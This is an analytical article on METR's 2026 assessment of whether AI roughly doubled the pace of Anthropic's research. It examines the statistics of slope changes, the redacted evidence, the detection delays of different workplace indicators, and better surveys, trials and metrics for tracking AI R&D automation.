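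| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, November | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment, November | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The public figures before November suggested that Anthropic was well below two. But the system cards and METR's analysis do not cover the same models. METR explained in Infobae that its figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it had included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

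### What METR could see

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, it received benchmark scores for internal models, historical records of algorithmic efficiency, and data on training compute, headcount and spending on agents. It also received staff surveys by team and counts of merged code for the whole company and for some research teams, and it conducted about 15 interviews with key employees. METR therefore had nearly every kind of workplace evidence that companies have used to judge research automation, and direct measurements of how quickly the models improved.

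Anthropic withheld a few items from METR that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the best informed about measuring acceleration at the company. METR reached its own conclusions, but it based them on Anthropic's measurements and had help from Anthropic's analysts, so it would have had little chance of finding a mistake in how Anthropic scored its models.

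METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Research usually yields diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, so METR thought a marked increase in a company's overall pace would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, includes this reasoning and reports that the team still disagreed at the end. Most people who worked on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

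### How a change in slope is estimated

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. An analyst plots each model's score against a date and asks whether the line through the points becomes steeper. The simplest way to do this is to fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date:

S = α + β·t + γ·max(0, t − τ) + ε

S is a model's score, t is its date and τ is the date at which the slope may have changed. Before τ, the last term but one is zero and scores rise by β points a year. After τ, they rise by β + γ points a year. The constant α sets the starting level and ε is whatever the lines fail to explain. The acceleration factor is the new slope divided by the old one:

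(β + γ) / β

Anthropic's range of factors for Mythos Preview in April came from moving the breakpoint τ, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes. When Anthropic placed the change at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it placed the change at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, growth went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The old slope barely differs between the two versions, but the new one more than doubles because so little time had passed since Opus 4.6.

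A short period makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in the scores. The same post gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's chart, with two months between them. That is eight points in two months, or 48 points a year. If the true difference were six points, the slope would be 36 points a year, a quarter less. Over a full year, the same two-point error would change the slope by only two points. METR had about a year of data after its break in October 2025, including scores for three further models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August and September, and in September and October, respectively.

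METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, a date that exists for both released and unreleased models. Using release dates for older models and internal dates for unreleased ones would make the trend line look steeper than it was. For example, if a company usually started using models internally three months before release, the gap between the two groups would shrink by three months.

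In METR's main analysis, scores after October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we read that interval as a rough probability distribution, the true factor has about a 40 percent chance of being two or more. But the interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or how METR built its scoring scale.

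The choice of scale mattered a great deal. There is no natural unit for converting benchmark results into index points. Going from 50 to 60 percent on an easy test is not obviously worth as much as going from 5 to 15 percent on a hard one. The index therefore relies on an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. For example, suppose that scores rose by 15 points a year before the break and 28.5 points a year after it, an increase by a factor of 1.9. If another assumption placed the hardest tasks closer together, so that the recent gains were worth 40 percent fewer points, the new slope would be about 17 points a year and the factor would be 1.14. When METR varied this assumption, its estimates of the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

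This wide range qualifies a reassuring summary by Rodriguez, who reports that METR changed its statistical methods, switched benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the earlier rate. The result is much less robust to the assumption about difficulty, which the data can't settle.

### What could be mistaken for an acceleration

A single large jump in ability can look like a lasting change of pace. As an invented example, suppose that a company's models improve by 15 points a year before and after October 2025, and that one unusually large training run adds six points halfway through the year after that date. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would have a slope of 24 points a year, 1.6 times the old one. The effect fades as data accumulate. Over three years, with the same jump in the middle, the slope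 would be 18 points a year, only 1.2 times the old one.

According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord objects to METR's estimate because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. When Ord allows for this gain, the acceleration falls to about 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but this doesn't answer Ord, because compute can grow at the same average rate and still arrive in steps. A step shortly after the break will steepen the line.

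The unreleased models are better evidence against his reading. If Mythos had been a one-time jump, progress after it should have returned to the old slope from a higher starting point. Brinsa reports that the newer internal models instead made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz agrees that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos, but thinks the internal models rule that out. However, three models trained within a few months are a small sample, and they may share advances that won't recur at the same rate.

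Rodriguez also reports a different reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says the index was the one part of METR's analysis that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's argument therefore weakens the published case considerably, but outsiders can't judge how much it weakens METR's full case, including the redacted evidence.

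An unusually slow baseline would also inflate the ratio. METR lists this as one reason its estimate might be too high, because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally low. If the company's ordinary pace was a quarter faster than its pace before October 2025, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this problem by comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate.

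Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's headline comparison starts in March 2024, which avoids most of the slower period. But the index data went back further, and METR had the score of an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. If a fitted baseline includes data from before spring 2024, it mixes that slower growth into the old rate, and some of the apparent acceleration of late 2025 would be the 2024 acceleration counted again.

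On the other hand, the baseline does not look especially slow next to the rest of the industry. Anthropic's old slope was about 15.5 points a year on its own index, and Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024 on a similar one. The comparison is loose because the two indices use different benchmarks. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own past ones, which is more awkward for METR. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. Rodriguez notes that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

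To test whether a trend has changed at all, rather than by how much, Epoch AI fits several candidate curves, such as a straight line and one that steepens over time, and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. This guards against choosing a bend just because it suits the existing points. The method works best with many AI models on both sides of the bend, but METR had about a year of models to work with.

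Finally, the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it could overstate progress on the messier parts of research. METR says it could also understate progress, because some growth rates had increased again recently, further automation could speed research up more, and AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects. For example, scores on mathematical benchmarks did not accelerate much while models were solving famous open problems.

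### Why METR credited AI with most of the speed-up

Faster improvement can have causes other than AI automating research. Anthropic had argued in April that human researchers caused the bend in its index at Mythos Preview, and METR agreed that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But METR judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration.

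METR reached this figure partly by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, it thought that hiring, new data or a large research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the bend appears in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

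One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another described finding promising directions because staff could give Claude ten ideas at once and see what worked. AI could plausibly speed up research this way even if people still choose the direction. But one researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor in the speed-up, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

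The 80 percent figure is METR's subjective estimate, and its timing argument has a weakness, because anything that grew during that year would line up with the bend. Claude's coding ability improved steadily while Anthropic also grew quickly, hired people and spent more on computing power. METR saw records that might separate these causes, such as headcount and the attribution of progress to particular employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

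An overall factor of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the old rate, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have produced a factor of about 1.7. If the overall factor were exactly two, AI alone would have produced 1.8. On METR's figures, Anthropic could therefore have truthfully said even in October that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But its policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling, and 80 percent is surely substantial.

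### What the staff polls added

METR also had results from Anthropic's informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji reactions. In October, employees reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which implies about six times. In March, the median for Mythos Preview was four times.

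The models were improving about twice as fast as before, so taking the poll's factor of 12 as a measure of the company's pace would overstate it about sixfold. Some of that gap is expected, because personal speed always exceeds research speed when experiments wait for computing power. Redwood Research's formula accounts for this. With its middle value for the importance of labor, the formula would put overall progress at about 2.9 times its old rate if everyone at Anthropic really worked 12 times as fast. Working backward from a factor of 1.7 for AI's contribution gives a labor acceleration of about 3.8, about a third of what the employees reported.

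The gain reported in the polls tripled between March and October, while METR could describe the index over the whole year after October 2025 with a single steeper slope. Research may have sped up rapidly in the summer of 2026, as the polls suggest, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased again. But emoji votes on a question about personal productivity cannot distinguish a faster company from employees who have moved to work that suits AI.

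METR concluded only that the polls and interviews together were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. The polls conflict with Anthropic's April estimate that the pace would double only after a roughly fortyfold productivity gain. By October the pace had roughly doubled with a reported gain of twelvefold, so a company waiting for a poll result of 40 would have missed the change. Either the fortyfold requirement was far too high or the March and October polls measured different things.

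### The dispute over redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR could still disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

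METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal. For example, METR reported that it saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop capabilities from improving over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as new information came in. Since Anthropic redacted the analysis, a reader can't tell which considerations changed METR's mind or whether they might change it again.

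In his reply to METR, carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He argued that the redactions were justified because helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that concern METR, but he called the redactions a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing.

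McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of algorithms and training methods. It is much weaker for the difference between "less than two" and "about two," which would teach a competitor nothing about how to speed up. A company might still want to hide its exact pace from rivals and investors, but that commercial interest doesn't make disclosure dangerous. The August wording and the November redactions are separate problems, and the argument applies only to the redactions.

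Greater access also came with less openness. In October, METR reviewed another part of the same risk report, on the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without seeing training records or interviewing researchers, so their review contained less for Anthropic to redact.

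Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the investigation was worthwhile even with them. He supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the complete report. A legislature or regulator could examine the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors, which would address much of McCandlish's objection.

### Whether the July models had crossed the threshold

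In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the August report that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold at the time.

These two findings are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to come before the danger. METR was told that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A company in that position can improve its models twice as fast without losing control of the process. Crossing the threshold changes which precautions are due. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned to have made its models harder to steal by that point and to be monitoring everything that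 happened inside its AI development.

METR wrote "plausible," which is well short of saying that Anthropic was wrong. Its estimate of 1.9 is also for October, and it includes two models that Anthropic finished training after the July date. But the later models are still evidence about the pace in July. If the pace changed once, in October 2025, then July fell in the faster period and the new scores only make the estimate of that pace more precise. If the pace rose steadily through the year, from its old level to whatever gives an average of 1.9, it would have reached about 2.4 by mid-July. The pace in July would have been slow only if most of the acceleration came afterward, and Anthropic's private estimate of just under two, made before the later models arrived, counts against that.

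The overall acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right, or if the more pessimistic assumptions about task difficulty are correct, Anthropic was below the threshold in July and may still have been below it in October. The published evidence doesn't rule this out, and METR would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed already. The policy's wording supports her because it counts acceleration that the company "observes or expects." METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, so a company that had observed a factor of 1.9 would need a reason not to expect a factor of two. Her conclusion depends on METR's baseline being fair.

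The finding surprised some well-informed outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and later said he had been seriously wrong. Cotra's colleagues had not expected substantial acceleration either. But Mowshowitz points out that the Opus 5.5 system card had put the figure at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic amended the registration statement for its planned public share sale. Rodriguez says that in the latest filing, Anthropic considers itself past its own threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The filing concerns November, so it does not settle where the company stood in July, but it does suggest that the August statement was out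 of date within about three months.

Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. It had released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. McCandlish had promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it would take.

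## How soon each kind of evidence arrived, and in which direction it erred

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's August statement about the pace of its research until METR published in November. Other workplace evidence became public much faster, some of it within three weeks, but it was less informative about the pace of research.

In the table, the delay is the time from the end of the period measured to publication, except for METR's review, where it is counted from July 15, the date its finding concerns. The last column gives the likely error in treating each result as a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

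| Evidence | Period measured | Published | Delay | Claim | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | About 1 month | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Too low |
| METR's repeat trial | August to late 2025 | February 24, 2026 | About 2 months | Tasks took about 6% less time, but the data are unreliable | Too low |
| Survey on Opus 4.6 | Around its release | February 2026 | Weeks at most | 0 of 16 staff saw a replacement for an entry-level researcher | Too low |
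| Poll on Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | About 1 month | Staff were 4 times as productive | Too high |
| Anthropic's merged code | Second quarter of 2026 | June 2026 | None; the quarter had not ended | 8 times as much code per engineer | Too high |
| Anthropic's automation index | August 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 17 days | Claude led 26% of the research | Either way |
| OpenAI's task success rates | January–July 2026 | September 6, 2026 | About 5 weeks | Agents could do an intern's research tasks | Either way |
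| Anthropic's risk report | Models up to July 15, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 30 days | Research was faster, by less than a factor of 2 | Probably too low |
| METR's review of that report | The same models | November 5, 2026 | 113 days | The models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold | Either way |

The delays are short partly because of when the counting starts. A company that surveys its staff in the week of a release gets an answer quickly because it asks before almost anyone has used the model, so the answer is closer to a forecast than to evidence from the workplace.

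### The four stages of delay

Evidence of a model's effects arrives only after staff use the model, data accumulate, analysts interpret the data, and someone discloses the result. These stages can overlap, as they did at Anthropic, where staff kept using new models while METR studied older ones.

Accumulation took up most of the first trial, which needed about five months of completed tasks and roughly one more month to reach publication. It also limits how early anyone can see a change in the rate of progress. Suppose that a company's models improve by 15 points a year on a capabilities index, that the rate then doubles, and that a new model arrives every two months. Suppose also that each score has a random error of about two points. The standard error of the new slope is the size of that error divided by the spread of the models' dates:

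SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here σ is the error in each score, tᵢ is the date of each model in years and t̄ is their average date. After four months, the company has three models and a standard error of 8.5 points a year. A doubling adds 15 points a year, which is less than two standard errors and could easily be mistaken for noise. After six months and four models, the standard error falls to 5.4, and the doubling becomes fairly clear. An acceleration by a factor of 1.5 would take most of a year to become clear. The company could shorten this stage by training models more often or measuring something else, but not by providing more access or being more open.

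### From July 15 to November 5

METR published its review 113 days after the July 15 date. It took 28 days to begin work at Anthropic, on August 12, then worked there for 78 days and published seven days after finishing, so most of the delay was analysis.

Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's earlier time horizon plot as four months, or about 120 days. At that rate, the length of task that the best models can complete grows over 113 days by a factor of:

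2^(113/120) ≈ 1.92

If Anthropic's best model could do ten-hour tasks on July 15, its best model on November 5 could do tasks of about 19 hours. Anthropic had finished training two more internal models in the meantime, and METR's finding covered the July models, which could do tasks only about half as long as the newest ones could.

Naam would dispute using a benchmark's doubling time here, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete has grown more slowly. Between March and October, the rough horizons implied by OpenAI's success rates grew at a pace equal to about 66 percent per 113 days at 50 percent reliability, and 12 percent at 80 percent. By the 80 percent measure, the evidence would have been much less out of date. But METR was asking whether Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, and at 1.9 times the earlier pace, the company would have made as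 much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in about seven months.

If the July models had crossed the threshold at all, the true detection delay is probably longer than the delay counted from July 15. That is the date to which the judgment applies, and staff had already been using some of the models for weeks or months.

### What Anthropic knew before the public did

Anthropic completed its risk report 30 days after July 15, and in the private version Anthropic already considered it plausible that the acceleration exceeded a factor of two. The public waited another 83 days for a judgment that Anthropic's analysts had partly made by August 14. Someone inside the company waited a month at most.

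The jump in merged code became public about two months after Anthropic could have seen it in its own records. METR sent Anthropic its objections to the Opus 4.6 survey on March 25, 44 days before they became public.

Anthropic's staff need early evidence to decide on security and monitoring, and they can act on an uncertain private estimate. Regulators, other developers and the public can act only on what reaches them. A single figure for detection delay would hide this difference, because a company could shorten its own delay to days and leave the public's unchanged.

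Outside tests don't eliminate the delay either. The November capability results from Kinniment and colleagues cover public models, so any time a model spends in internal use before release delays outsiders' results further. Evaluators working continuously inside the company would remove the 28 days before METR's arrival and could do their analysis alongside the research. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish explained that this commitment is separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier. Embedded evaluators would still need the company's permission to publish.

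### How much a reassuring survey should count

While it waits for better evidence, a company may rely on a survey, and the question is how far a reassuring result should lower its estimate of the risk. As an invented example, suppose that an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that if it has, a staff survey still comes back "not crossed" 60 percent of the time, because the staff lack experience of the model or the question hides their doubts. If the model has not crossed the threshold, the survey comes back "not crossed" 95 percent of the time. After that result, the probability that the model has crossed is:

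(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 0.14

The survey lowers the estimate from 20 to about 14 percent. A company that would strengthen its safeguards at a 10 percent risk should do so under either estimate. The opposite result would have raised the estimate to about 67 percent, because the staff in this example rarely give a false alarm.

The analyst would need seven surveys in a row with the same reassuring result and independent errors to lower the estimate to 1 percent. Surveying the same colleagues seven times would not help, since whatever misled them the first time would probably mislead them again. A single survey would be enough only if it missed a crossed threshold less than 4 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the miss rate of such a survey at an AI company, and doing so is hard because it requires cases in which the truth later became known.

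### Errors in opposite directions

In the table, two cases probably err high and four probably err low. Self-reports tend to run high because people compare their work with an imagined month without AI and count tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. Trials that let people choose their tasks run low because participants withhold the tasks AI helps with most.

These two errors have separate causes, so they need not be equal in size. Suppose a trial measures a speed uplift of 1.06 and a survey of the same people gives 2. If the staff exaggerate and hardly anyone withheld tasks from the trial, the true uplift might be 1.1. If the staff are nearly right and the trial missed the most important work, it might be 1.9. Both cases fit the same two measurements, and the average of 1.53 is wrong in both.

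A correction factor would need evidence on how large each error is. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people. Surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. The difference could therefore come from exaggeration or from better tools. People don't always overestimate their gains, either, since the freelancers in GitHub's Copilot trial underestimated theirs.

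The errors also change as models improve. As developers come to depend on AI, they withhold more work from trials, which pushes trial results further down. They also have more quick, low-value tasks available, which pushes reported speed further up. Even if averaging the two gave the right answer in 2025, it might not in later years.

Treating the results as rough limits would be more defensible. A trial that lost the cases where AI helped most gives a probable minimum, and a poll about speed gives a probable maximum. But at Anthropic in October 2026, the range would have run from slightly above 1x to 12x, which includes the gains of 3.5x and 5.3x that Kwa's and Redwood's models require for a doubling of progress and excludes only Anthropic's earlier estimate of 40x. A range this wide can't show whether a company has doubled its progress.

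### Better surveys and trials

METR's recommended repairs to the Opus 4.6 survey, such as finer answer options, are easy to make. In the example above, suppose that letting staff enter exact probabilities cut the share of crossed thresholds that the survey misses from 60 to 30 percent, because several people who privately put the chance at 40 percent could report it. A reassuring result would then lower the estimate from 20 to about 7 percent. The change would add no delay, but it would not make staff better judges of a model they had barely used.

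METR's advice to survey managers or productivity researchers addresses a different problem, but there are fewer of them to survey, and they may share the same optimism. METR also wants to survey the same participants repeatedly to compare the uplift they predicted with the uplift they later report. This would identify people who predict carelessly, but both figures would still be opinions.

METR has a bolder proposal for checking how much people value AI, by taking it away from some of them for a month. Economists have a standard procedure for setting the payment. Each participant names the smallest amount for which they would give up AI, and the organizer then draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the amount named, the participant receives that price and loses access. Otherwise, they keep access and receive nothing. Because the amount named affects whether the deal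 goes through but not the price, people do best by naming their true value.

Among participants who named the same amount, chance alone decides who loses access, so a company could also compare the output of those who lost it with that of those who kept it during the month. Anyone who named more than the highest possible price would never lose access, so this comparison would leave out the people who depend on AI most. The company would at least know how many there were, which METR could not know about the developers who ignored its invitations.

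An AI company would lose little research output by withdrawing AI from 5 percent of its research staff for a month. If AI had made those people 1.5 times as productive, the company would lose about 1.7 percent of its output that month. Even if they could do nothing without AI, it would lose only 5 percent. The measurement would be imperfect, because colleagues who kept their access would probably help, which would hide some of the effect, and people out of practice at writing code by hand would struggle more than they did in 2024.

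METR lists several other trial designs. One would randomly assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers could then no longer avoid randomization by withholding particular tasks, and what they learned from AI on one task could not speed up a no-AI task. METR expects more developers to refuse to take part under this design, because half of them would have to give up AI completely for the length of the trial.

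Randomizing by developer also makes small uplifts harder to detect. Suppose METR ran a trial with 56 developers and 14 tasks each, close to the size of its repeat trial. With the variability that Lijo's calculations imply, randomizing by task could reliably detect an uplift of about 1.14. If some developers are also persistently faster or slower than others relative to their own forecasts, typically by 40 percent, randomizing by developer could reliably detect only uplifts of about 1.4 or more. A company worried about a large speed-up might accept this, but the trial would provide little evidence about a modest one.

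Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, would shorten the accumulation stage and reduce refusals, because people are more willing to work without AI for a week than for months. If developers agreed in advance to record everything they worked on that week, METR could see what they left out. But a week-long trial favors small jobs and people who already know the tools, and it is too short to show whether faster coding leads to better research.

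Participants can't withhold tasks when the tasks are fixed, but these trials cost more as AI becomes more useful. If AI makes a task ten times as fast, and equal numbers of people do it with and without AI, about 91 percent of the paid hours go to the people without it. METR expects randomized trials to become more expensive for this reason. Its pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 avoided this cost by giving every participant a model.

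### Records that companies could keep continuously

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including algorithmic efficiency and research spending, the two that METR suggested to Anthropic. The others include tests of AI systems, staff surveys, and records of how a company uses staff time and computing power. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

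Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same test score. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, efficiency triples each year, and it would have to rise 27-fold in a year to double the overall pace without extra growth in computing power. Over one quarter, efficiency would rise 1.3-fold at the ordinary rate and 2.3-fold at the faster one. A company that measured efficiency to within 20 or 30 percent could therefore notice a sustained doubling of the overall pace in a few months, perhaps sooner than from the scores of its finished models. But efficiency jumps when a new technique works, so one good quarter would not establish a faster trend. The gains also appear only after the research has succeeded, so efficiency is still a lagging indicator.

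Chan and colleagues class capability tests as leading indicators, but warn that these tests soon saturate and cannot show how far away automation is. Spending also moves early, and they suggest tracking computing costs as a share of all research spending, since a rising share could mean that machines are replacing labor. The share also rises when a company buys more chips for bigger training runs, so the part spent on running agents internally is more informative.

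According to OpenAI, agent use by its researchers at the 90th percentile rose 105 percent between September and October, compared with 62 percent for the median researcher, so the ratio between them grew from about 7.6 to 9.6. If an ordinary researcher costs $4,000 per working day (an invented figure), agents' share of the combined cost of researcher and agents at the median rose from 27 to 38 percent in that month. No trial or capabilities index could detect a change that quickly. But the increase shows only that researchers ran more agents, and list prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI.

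Another proposal, from Chan and colleagues, is that a shrinking research staff could be a sign of automation. But Anthropic was hiring quickly during the year in which METR found that the company's progress had doubled, so this metric would have pointed the wrong way. A company may well want more researchers when each one gets more done.

Two of the other metrics would fill gaps in the evidence so far. One is the share of AI-produced code and analyses later found to be defective, broken down by how closely people had checked it. This would help show how much of an eightfold rise in merged code was useful. The other is a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. A company has to grant each permission before agents can use it, so changes to the list have exact dates and can be reported without waiting for data to accumulate. The list would not show how well agents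 perform these actions.

Disclosure remains the hardest stage to shorten. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues think some metrics are too sensitive for that, and suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as totals for the whole industry. Keeping each company's figures confidential would address McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap, but industry totals would make a change at one company harder to see. If one of five equally weighted companies doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20 percent. The government would need each company's figures to know which one to question.

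Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers divide their time between coding, running experiments, reviewing AI's work and other activities. These records would replace people's memories and show what share of work AI has sped up, which estimates such as Redwood's depend on. Those estimates use the share of time each activity took before AI. A company that installed the software in late 2026 could track later changes, but it could not recover how its researchers had spent their time in 2024.
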